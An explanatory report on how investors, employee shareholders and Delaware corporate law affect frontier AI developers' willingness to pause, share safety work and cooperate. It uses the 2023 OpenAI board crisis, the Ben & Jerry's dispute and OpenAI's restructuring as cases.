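# How investors and corporate governance affect frontier AI developers' cooperation on safety

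## How investors influence a company, and what directors may give up for safety

Corporate governance is the law, contracts and customs that determine who controls a company and whose interests they must serve. It matters for artificial intelligence because a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they use investors' money to do it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models, both began with unusual legal structures meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. Both then raised billions of dollars from investors who expect a return. Lawyers, economists and people who worry about AI disagree about how much that money affects what the companies do about safety, especially their willingness to cooperate on it.

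This section considers three decisions made by frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. First, a developer can share or keep its compute (the chips and data-centre time used to train and run models), its data, and its findings about how models fail. Second, it can slow down, either by halting training or release or by paying for research that may produce nothing to sell for years. A unilateral pause is a halt made without any assurance that competitors will halt too. Third, it can join safety cooperation, which is joint action by competing developers to reduce risk, such as testing each other's models or agreeing on limits.

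In all three cases, the company gives something up now, while much of the benefit goes to people who own no part of it. So it matters a good deal who can pressure the people making the decision.

### Owners and managers

Shareholders own a company's shares, but directors run it and hire executives who know far more about the business than either group. Executives can use the freedom this gives them to overpay themselves, expand the company to increase their own power, or spend shareholders' money on causes they care about. Economists call this the agency problem, and most of the tools investors use today are meant to limit it.

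An outside investor can see how much a six-month safety delay costs, but he usually can't check whether the danger was real, so he struggles to tell a prudent pause from a chief executive's personal project. Managers can also have reasons for caution that investors don't share, because a manager's career depends on one company while an investor may have money in fifty. The unsigned *Harvard Law Review* note *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) points out that venture capitalists invest in many companies in the hope of one or two enormous successes, which gives them a reason to encourage risky strategies at each company.

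Unsafe products can also result from honest mistakes. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss (2026) separates conflict problems, where managers knowingly put something else ahead of safety, from competence problems, where they fail to see the hazard. Taking power away from investors helps with conflict problems, but it may make competence problems worse if the new people in charge know less about the technology than the founders did.

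### How investors get their way

Investors' formal influence comes from their votes as shareholders. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. They almost never vote on whether to release a model, so their votes matter mainly because directors who want to keep their seats consider what shareholders want. Companies can be structured to weaken this influence. Some have dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than other shareholders. Anthropic gave a special class of shares to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes an arrangement in which the trust would eventually elect three of five directors, with one elected by investors through their preferred shares and one by founders and staff through their common shares.

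Investors can also influence a company without votes, by controlling its funding. Venture capitalists rarely give a startup all the money it will need at once. They invest in successive rounds, a practice known as staged financing, and their leverage grows as the startup runs out of cash. If existing investors refuse to fund the next round, the startup can look elsewhere, but other investors will wonder why the people who know the company best have declined. Weiss argues that an investor could use this leverage to demand the early release of an unsafe product, though he does not document a case of an investor doing so to a frontier developer.

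Recently, though, founders have arguably had more leverage than investors. The law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes AI financings in which sought-after founders cut back investors' protective rights, for example by letting investors veto a sale of the company only if it would return less than a set multiple of their money. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, cites the funding talks of Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, as an example of a founder keeping complete control of the board. Staged financing gives investors less influence when they are competing to fund a company than when money is scarcer than good founders. Even so, a developer that will need many billions more next year still has to care what next year's investors think.

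Investors that supply a developer's computing power have leverage that other investors lack. Few startups can build the data centres that a frontier model requires, and the large technology companies that own them have also bought stakes in developers: Microsoft in OpenAI, Google and Amazon in Anthropic. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that the company's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Weiss cites a count by the data firm PitchBook in which deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital that went into generative AI startups in 2023, up to mid-October. Corporate investors often want more than a financial return. In a survey of 79 corporate venture arms that Weiss also cites, only 11% ranked financial goals above strategic ones such as early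 access to technology. A cloud company may press a developer to move fast because it wants the model in its own products or wants to sell more computing time, and it may care little whether its shares in the developer ever pay out.

Once a company lists on a stock exchange, investors also influence it through the share price. A low price means that the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, reduces the pay of everyone who holds shares or options, and makes the company cheaper to take over. Private companies face a weaker form of this pressure at each funding round. Investors do seem to punish companies that fall behind in AI. The Harvard note attributes a fall of more than $120bn in Samsung's market value to fear that it was losing the AI race, and records a notable drop in Microsoft's shares on the news in November 2023 that OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman. Neither company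 had announced a costly safety measure, so these episodes are only indirect evidence of how markets would react to one. How listing itself affects long-term research is a separate question, which economists have studied extensively.

An investor who dislikes a decision can also sell. One sale does little, because the buyer presumably minds the decision less. Selling matters more when many holders sell together and push the price down, or when they sell to a bidder who then replaces the board. In a private company, a refusal to buy can hurt more than a sale. According to the note, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy OpenAI employees' shares during the Altman dispute, so the employees quickly learned what the board's decision might cost them.

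OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasized lawsuits when explaining their structures, and presented directors' legal duties to shareholders as a reason to avoid the standard corporation. Weiss thinks the risk of lawsuits is overblown, because venture investors who sue founders hurt their reputation with other founders, and startups can ask investors to sign covenants not to sue. Delaware's courts have tested such covenants.

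Startups have little cash and compete for highly paid staff, so they pay employees partly in shares. This makes employees investors who are unusually dangerous to the company, because they can leave and take its know-how with them. When OpenAI let employees sell shares in February 2024, the price valued the company at $80bn, up from $29bn the year before. Employees whose shares have nearly tripled in value on paper have a strong reason to oppose anything that might stop the next sale. But a researcher or founder can also threaten to quit because the company is being reckless. Weiss notes that a valued founder's threat to leave over safety policy could endanger a startup as much as an investor's threat to withhold money.

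*Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* (2024), a post from a research training programme, argues, probably rightly, that investors' power varies by company, type of decision and timescale. Markets reward profit-seekers on average and over long periods, but in any given month investors regularly fail to stop the companies they own from doing foolish things. The post's example is FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. It would therefore be odd to assume that investors can dictate whether a developer trains one particular model.

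### What Delaware law allows

Most American startups incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law determines what their boards may do when shareholders object. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a duty to act with care and loyalty. On the usual reading, Delaware also follows shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Directors may look after customers, employees or the public, but only as a way to make shareholders richer in the long run.

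In practice, directors can still adopt expensive safety measures because of the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that delays a model can say that a disaster would bring lawsuits, angry customers and hostile regulators, and a judge will hardly ever weigh that reasoning against the revenue the company gave up. Directors have less freedom when they are about to sell the company for cash, because the shareholders would no longer benefit from safety in the long run. Otherwise, an ordinary Delaware board can do quite a lot for safety if it is willing to give a business reason.

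Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) do not need a business reason to give up profit for safety. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both PBCs, and Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. It does not specify how much weight each should receive. A director satisfies this duty by making an informed and disinterested decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

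A shareholder might sue a PBC's board for spending heavily on a pause, claiming that the board gave too much weight to humanity. The directors would win if they showed that they had read the evidence, had no personal interest in the outcome and had reached a view that a sensible person could hold.

If the same board looks at the same evidence and decides against the pause, the people living with the risk can't challenge the decision, because under section 365 directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit or their own exposure. Shareholders can sue under section 367 if, alone or jointly, they hold at least 2% of the company. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lower of 2% and $2m worth of shares. In a private PBC worth $1,000bn, 2% is $20bn, so only the very largest holders could sue, but after a listing a moderately rich individual could. That individual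 would be asking a court to make their own shares worth less, and would face the same forgiving test that protected the cautious board. Unless the charter provides otherwise, even a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when the directors had no conflict of interest.

So PBC status allows directors to make a costly safety decision but rarely requires them to. The disclosure rules don't change this much. Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit, but each company can choose whether to publish the report or have an outsider certify it. Shareholders can also remove PBC status by a simple majority vote, according to *AI Governance*, published by the investment firm Variant. There is also little case law. Weiss cites a study by Michael Dorff and colleagues that counted 707 investments in Delaware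 PBCs between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall.

A company that wants binding rules has to get them from somewhere else, such as a charter clause or a contract with a regulator. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they obtained a binding commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security matters. *Update* (2026), by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions the two officials secured. Section 365 contains no similar requirement.

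### An invented example

The numbers that follow are made up, and they serve only to show where owners' interests and everyone else's come apart.

Suppose a developer is worth $1,000bn. Its engineers believe the next model could cause an accident that does $20,000bn of damage, and that a pause for more testing would cut the chance of such an accident by 0.5 percentage points. The pause would cost the company $30bn in lost business.

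For society the pause is a bargain. It avoids an expected loss of 0.5% of $20,000bn, which is $100bn, for $30bn.

The calculation is different for shareholders because they have limited liability. If the company owes more than it has, they lose the value of their shares but not their other assets. Even the worst accident would therefore cost them $1,000bn together. Cutting its probability by 0.5 percentage points is worth $5bn to them but would cost them $30bn, so they refuse, which is the right decision for their own financial interests.

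The $5bn is also a high estimate, because it assumes that the accident wipes out the company. If the courts never traced the damage to the developer, the owners would lose less and have even less reason to pause. Tougher liability law can bring the figure back up to $5bn but no higher, because a court that awards $20,000bn against a company with $1,000bn can collect only $1,000bn. To justify this pause by its shareholders' gains alone, the company would need a risk reduction of 3 percentage points, a pause costing less than $5bn, or a market value of $6,000bn. The case is weaker for a smaller developer. If it were worth $100bn, its owners would gain only $0.5bn from the same reduction in risk.

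The calculation also assumes that the owners have no other investments. An investor with shares in several competing developers, or in the whole economy, would lose money on those holdings too, which is one reason scholars study common ownership.

If the company is a PBC, its directors may count the full $100bn and order the pause, or they may decline to order it. They would very likely win in court either way. Whether they order the pause depends on who they are, who can replace them, and who can make the next year very difficult for them.

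### The case that missions yield to profit

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argues that legal safeguards can't contain the profit motive when the financial prize is this large, according to Matteo Gatti's 2024 review for Jotwell. Tallarita's article, *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, appeared in *Harvard Business Review* within weeks of the Altman dispute in 2023. Microsoft had no formal say over OpenAI, but it could offer jobs to Altman and his team and so acquire the substance of the company without paying its shareholders. Tallarita doubts that better drafting would fix this, because a company that truly bound itself to forgo profit would raise less capital than rivals with vaguer commitments. On this view, there is a selection effect in which developers with real constraints stay small, and those at the frontier are there partly because their constraints are loose.

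The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the way companies lose their social commitments "amoral drift". In their model of listed companies, a bidder offers a premium for a "clean" company, planning to make it "dirty" and more profitable. Many shareholders would rather it stayed clean, but each holds a tiny fraction and knows that one shareholder's choice won't decide the outcome, so none feels responsible and they sell. Boards can anticipate this and turn the company dirty first to keep their jobs. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximize profit, so the drift can happen even without a bidder. Hart and Zingales suggest defences such as charter provisions, dual-class shares and boards that resemble those of charitable foundations, all of which take power away from ordinary shareholders.

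*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* borrows the term and argues that AI companies have built these defences against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic insulated their boards from shareholders but gave equity to employees and cloud suppliers. These became what the note calls "superstakeholders", people and firms with a large claim on future profits who also provide something the company can't operate without. A salaried engineer or a supplier owed a fixed fee normally wants the company to stay steady and solvent. Once they own shares, they prefer more risk because they also gain from the upside. Superstakeholders therefore have a combination of motive and leverage that no ordinary shareholder has, and the new structures contain nothing to balance it.

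This fits the events of November 2023 well, as expected, since the note bases its theory on them. The note also acknowledges that its account of the board's thinking is speculation. Weiss, a critic of these structures, warns that two companies are too small a sample to show whether the structures work, and he bases his own case on the logic of startup finance. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that mission guardians, the directors or trustees who can override investors for the sake of the mission, may do too much as well as too little.

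A bigger difficulty is that drift looks the same from outside whatever causes it. If a developer drops a safety promise shortly after a funding round, its investors may have insisted, but its executives may equally have panicked over a rival's new model, a government may have made clear that it wanted speed, or the founders may never have been that committed. If investors were the cause, there should be some trace, such as a condition in a financing agreement, a threat to withhold money or a change in board members. In that case, developers whose founders hold most of the votes should also keep such promises more often, because their investors have much less to threaten them with. If those companies drop the same promises at about the same time, competition or the founders' own ambition is the more likely explanation.

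The proposed remedies have problems of their own. The Harvard note considers paying staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. It points out that safety is difficult to measure, that whoever measures it controls everyone's pay, and that a hazard may surface long after a three-year award has paid out. The note also considers debt that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission, or that turns into shares if it abandons the mission. A developer could use the proceeds to pay staff in cash, and would then have fewer superstakeholders. But investors willing to accept a worse return for the sake of humanity can supply only a small amount relative to the cost of a frontier model. Weiss has suggested that structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic may be better at advertising a commitment to safety than at enforcing one.

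### When safety pays

But investors often have selfish reasons to want safety. A bank that puts a model into its payment systems will pay for one that follows instructions. Accidents lead to lawsuits, and scandals attract regulators, who may apply lighter rules to a developer with a decent record. In a hypothetical example from Weiss, a startup worth $100m considers a safety feature with an even chance of raising its value to $120m, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90m, because the feature cost more than it saved. The company gains $5m on average, so an ordinary shareholder who cares nothing for the public should still vote for the feature.

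Much everyday safety work is probably like this. A software company, for example, doesn't need a mission guardian to tell it that its product shouldn't leak customers' data.

The reply fails when the harm falls on people who aren't customers and can't sue, or when it is so large that the company would go bankrupt long before it could pay in full. It is weak when buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one that claims to be careful. An investor who plans to sell in two years also has little interest in an accident that might happen in ten, unless the eventual buyer would pay less because of that risk. And in a race where the first company to reach some capability takes most of the market, a cautious developer may go out of business even if some customers value caution.

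Of the three decisions, testing a product before sale is the easiest to defend to investors, because it mostly pays for itself. Sharing safety findings has some financial benefit, because it can help prevent a disaster at one developer that leads to regulation of all of them, but it also gives competitors findings that cost money to produce. A unilateral pause is the hardest to defend, because customers go elsewhere and a rival may build the dangerous model anyway.

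Safety cooperation can change that last calculation. If $26bn of the $30bn cost of the invented developer's pause is business that rivals would take, the pause costs only $4bn when the rivals pause too. The owners still value the lower risk at $5bn. Shareholders who were right to refuse a pause by their company alone should therefore vote for a joint one, even if they are no more public-spirited than before, as long as they believe the rivals will really stop.

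## OpenAI's failed dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him five days later. The directors had full legal authority to remove him, and the company's investors had no vote. People have argued ever since about who in effect overruled the board. More evidence is available on this than on most boardroom disputes because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 and his lawyers questioned many of those involved under oath.

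### A board with no shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners, and its directors chose their own successors. Donations could not pay for the computing power they wanted, so in 2019 they moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors. The nonprofit's directors kept control of the subsidiary. Investors agreed to a cap on their profits, which was up to a hundred times their investment according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. They also received a written warning that they might lose everything and would be wise to think of the money as a donation. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, the directors were obligated only to the mission, which was to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most paid work) that is safe and benefits all of humanity.

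Microsoft held 49% of the subsidiary. Quartz (2026) lists its investments as $1bn in 2019, $2bn in 2021 and $10bn in 2023, but most of the last sum had not arrived when the dispute began. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*, reported that much of it was due in stages and as cloud computing. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it therefore controlled OpenAI's next instalment of funding and the computers that ran OpenAI's models.

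Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. OpenAI's rules barred independent directors from owning any of the company.

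### The five days

At noon on Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They announced publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. Microsoft had a few minutes' notice of the announcement. The board made Mira Murati, the technology chief, interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest.

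Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI and its new leadership, but privately it pressed the directors to reinstate Altman. Other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, did the same, as did OpenAI's executives. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty, and one of them answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. In sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever confirmed that Toner had said something like this. The remark is a defensible reading of a nonprofit director's duties. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with it in extreme circumstances, but that this was not such a case.

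On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by the dismissal. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, with colleagues, to run a new research team. According to Fortune (2023), the announcement came a few hours before the stock market opened on Monday.

That day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft too unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

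On Wednesday 22 November the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. He faced an internal investigation (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*) and did not get his board seat back until the following March. D'Angelo was the only director to stay. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

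### Was it about safety?

Early press accounts described the dismissal as a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it. There was some truth in this. Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's, and some directors thought he was releasing products too fast and telling them too little about the releases.

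The sworn evidence is more about honesty. Sutskever testified that he had prepared a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people they concerned. One accusation involved the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. When a lawyer asked whether the model had gone through the review, Sutskever said he didn't know.

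The jury in Oakland heard similar complaints in May 2026. McCauley testified that the directors worried about Altman's resistance to oversight, about lies, and about what his senior managers were telling them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had thought OpenAI's structure could withstand investors, but it depended on the chief executive keeping the board informed. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman rejected such descriptions under cross-examination. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, gave colleagues a more personal explanation in an email from the Sunday of the 2023 crisis, writing that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over a variety of issues (Internal Tech Emails, 2026).

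The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. Musk had claimed that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, so the jury did not decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

Safety and honesty are hard to separate here, because directors can't oversee a dangerous technology if the chief executive misleads them about it. But the dispute was over who controlled the company. The directors had not ordered a pause in development, and investors were not opposing one. The dispute bears on safety because a board that can't remove its chief executive will also struggle to make him stop a training run.

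### Who had the leverage

Pressure from investors alone was not enough to reverse the dismissal. Microsoft and Thrive began lobbying almost at once, but after two days of it the board still hired Shear. Investors also had weak grounds to sue, given the warning they had received and because the directors had no duty to make them money. Fried and Reiter's account of the pressure on the board includes no threat to sue.

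The board changed course only after the employees' letter. The employees were probably decisive, because the board could replace a chief executive in an afternoon, as it did twice, but couldn't replace 700 people who knew how to build its models. But the employees needed somewhere to go together, and Microsoft had offered it. The American Bazaar reports from the trial that within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and potentially much of the staff. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He testified that he had feared a mass departure and wanted to keep the pair from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

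Microsoft needed the staff just as much. Without them, it would have had two new executives and a 49% stake in a company with no employees. Microsoft could also have threatened to withhold the computing power it supplied to OpenAI, but the accounts of those days do not show it doing so. It may not have needed to, since the directors knew that OpenAI relied on Microsoft's servers.

The staff sided with Altman because many of them were about to become rich from selling shares. Fortune (2023) reported on the Sunday of the crisis that venture firms had been negotiating to buy existing shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86bn. These buyers had little influence, and most of it came through the employees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that outside investors considered marking OpenAI's shares down to zero. After Altman returned, the sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation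 of $80bn.

Employee shares can constrain a board even when investors have no votes. OpenAI's outside directors held no shares in the company, while its staff held a lot, so the two groups saw the dismissal very differently. A board that orders a long pause just before a share sale should expect similar opposition from staff, because the employees who have to carry out the order would lose money.

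But money isn't the only explanation for the staff's reaction. The directors had accused a popular chief executive of dishonesty without giving the staff an example. McCauley testified that she had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal an evil coup, so the staff were hearing a lot from Altman's side. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, and that he had not worried about losing his own shares, although his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth.

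If employees thought their OpenAI shares would be worthless without Altman, they had little to lose by threatening to abandon them, so the letter is about as consistent with greed as with loyalty. It would be hard to test whether employees with more unsold shares were more likely to sign, because nine in ten signed, leaving few non-signers for comparison.

Altman later said in a podcast interview, quoted by California Insider, that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure of its own. A lawyer raised the interview at the trial.

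### The proposal to merge with Anthropic

During the weekend, OpenAI's directors also discussed merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership under the proposal. He joined a call with Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal, but he recalled that the other directors were more supportive, with Toner the most supportive.

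In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied making the call happen and disagreed that the other directors had favoured a merger. It is safe to say that the two companies talked, and Sutskever recalled the talks as extremely brief.

A merger would have ended the race between two frontier developers, so the reason it failed matters. The Marketing AI Institute suggests that the two companies' agreements with their investors probably prevented it. This is plausible, since both had taken large sums from competing cloud companies, but it is a guess, and Sutskever said he didn't know what the obstacles were.

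### When guardians do too much

Most critics of OpenAI's structure think that the guardians of its mission will do too little to protect it. Nobody can write a contract that rewards a guardian for benefiting humanity, while investors, founders and staff constantly press for something more profitable. This worry underlies the "amoral drift" argument.

Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but they think guardians may also do too much. A guardian answers to nobody, can't easily lose the job, and loses nothing from a mistake, so may make a reckless decision that hurts investors and sets back the mission as the guardians understand it. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and believe OpenAI's directors caused it in 2023. The investors came close to losing everything. Altman stayed, while three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Sutskever and Murati, whom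 press reports had described as among the more safety-minded people at the company, eventually left OpenAI.

Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an 11-seat board on which nine independent directors would choose one another. These directors were responsible for the brand's integrity and its social mission, which then meant things like sustainable farming and charity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont in 2008.

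In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors decided, over Unilever's objections, not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel. They did not want it sold in the occupied territories, and Israeli law barred Zinger from refusing to sell there while selling in Israel. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the business he had run under licence, with the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

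The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. They are challenging the changes in court.

### How far the comparison holds

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked tolerably for 20 years before it failed, and Anthropic's has yet to face a comparable crisis, so nobody can estimate a failure rate from these cases. Fried and Reiter do not claim that such boards always fail. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

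The damage to investors is uncertain in both cases. Unilever lost almost $10bn of market value around the time of the licence announcement, but it also published disappointing results in the same few days. OpenAI's investors faced a real danger over the weekend, but the company was valued at $80bn three months later, so it is hard to count the episode as a loss for them.

Harm to the mission is even harder to show. The directors of Ben & Jerry's wanted one specific thing and got its opposite, but to show the same at OpenAI we would need to know what its directors wanted. If they were trying to make the company safer, they probably failed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. If they were trying to remove a chief executive they thought was lying to them, they also failed, but ordinary boards without a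 mission dismiss chief executives for the same reason. Fried and Reiter reply that the double trouble followed whatever the motive. That reply works for the harm to investors, but we can't show that the directors defeated their own purpose without knowing what it was.

The departures are also weak evidence. Sutskever, who left in 2024, testified that he had a big new vision that suited a new company better, so he might have left anyway.

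The two boards also had very different powers. OpenAI's directors controlled the whole company on paper, while those at Ben & Jerry's couldn't even stop Unilever from giving the Israeli business away. Both boards lost to people who controlled something the business needed. One could therefore read these cases as showing that the boards had too little power rather than too much, since they couldn't enforce their decisions.

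The board's inexperience caused some of the trouble at OpenAI. Sutskever blamed it and called the process rushed, and Nadella complained that a director should have contacted him beforehand. A more experienced board would have prepared an explanation for the staff and consulted Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier. But consulting more people would also have given Altman time to organize, so directors in that position have to choose between building support first and acting by surprise. OpenAI's directors chose surprise, and Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear".

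Fried and Reiter doubt that directors appointed by investors would have caused either crisis. They expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy Anthropic's termination clause, which lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians. Such a clause would have given OpenAI's investors a formal way to overrule the board in 2023, though they turned out not to need one.

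## OpenAI's change from a capped-profit company to a public benefit corporation

In 2018 OpenAI promised that, in some circumstances, it would stop competing to build advanced AI and help a competitor instead. It was then a small nonprofit with no investors who could object. By the end of October 2025 its business was a public benefit corporation (PBC) worth about $500bn, and some of its investors had made their funding conditional on the conversion.

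### The promise to stop and help a rival

OpenAI first published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018, according to the software developer Willison (2026). OpenAI feared that the final stretch of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The two sides would settle the details case by case, but the Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

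OpenAI's directors would have to judge for themselves whether a rival shared their values, took safety seriously and was likely to finish before them. When competitors release similar models within weeks of each other, each can reasonably believe that it will finish first, in which case none of them has to stop.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it put no investor's money at risk in 2018, but after 2019 investors would have borne most of the cost of keeping it. OpenAI would lose its customers by leaving the market, and assisting the rival would presumably mean lending it researchers, computing power and unpublished methods. Much of the company's value would therefore pass to the rival's owners. A developer could lose its whole business by keeping this promise, rather than the few months of business it would lose in a unilateral pause. Fried and Reiter record that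 investors received a written warning that the Charter's principles came before any obligation to make a profit. Investors might still recover something if the rival paid for the help, perhaps in shares, which the Charter doesn't rule out.

The Charter's promise still stands, but weakly. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required OpenAI to keep the Charter as the principles by which the new company would pursue its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. The campaigners also asked OpenAI to explain how it would carry out the promise.

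In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list that left out the Charter's promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer do so, although the Charter on the company's website still included the promise in June. Altman wrote instead that he expects periods when OpenAI must collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Investors should find this easier to accept than stepping aside, because their company would not be the only one to slow down.

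Nobody appears to have invoked the promise in the 2026 debate about slowing AI development. OpenAI could have done so on 30 November 2026, when it called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. The document argued that standards should not leave more cautious developers at a competitive disadvantage, but did not mention OpenAI's earlier offer to accept the largest possible disadvantage. Pressure from investors is one explanation for the change in attitude. Another is that OpenAI's position had changed, since a small laboratory that expects to lose can promise to help the winner more easily than a company that expects to win. An early email about founding OpenAI, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, said it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first.

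### How the profit cap worked

Any profit above an investor's cap went to the nonprofit. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment, or $100bn.

A hypothetical investor who puts in $10m with a cap of 100 times the investment can receive at most $1bn. If the investor's share of the profits comes to $400m, the cap has no effect. If it comes to $3bn, the investor keeps $1bn and the nonprofit receives the other $2bn.

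The cap also changes which risks the investor wants the company to take. Suppose the investment is on course to pay $1bn, and managers could rush out a model that has a 50% chance of tripling that sum and a 50% chance of ruining the company. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $1.5bn on average, so an investor who cares only about money will want to take it. With returns capped at $1bn, the investor receives either $1bn or nothing, an average of $0.5bn, and will prefer to wait.

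This reason for caution disappears when the investment is far below its cap. An investor on course to receive $100m would gain from the same gamble with or without the cap. Later investors were further from any cap than early ones because they bought at higher prices. OpenAI was worth $157bn in October 2024, so someone who invested then with a cap of 100 times their investment would not have reached it until the company was worth $15.7tn, assuming it issued no new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that applied just before the restructuring, so outsiders can't tell how much they still restrained anyone.

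In the example, the cap leaves the nonprofit, rather than the investor, tempted to gamble, because the nonprofit would gain $2bn if the rushed model succeeded. OpenAI relied on the nonprofit's directors to resist that temptation because they had a duty to the mission and no personal claim on the money.

### Money that depended on conversion

OpenAI raised $6.6bn from investors in late 2024. According to Mint, the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company, where investors could hold shares with no cap on profits and might sit on the board.

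Debt would have been a serious burden for OpenAI. Unlike shareholders, lenders can demand repayment whether or not a company has made a profit, and they are repaid before shareholders if it goes bankrupt. OpenAI would have owed billions of dollars while it needed to raise even more for computing power. Other investors would also have been reluctant to put in money that might go straight to repaying the previous round.

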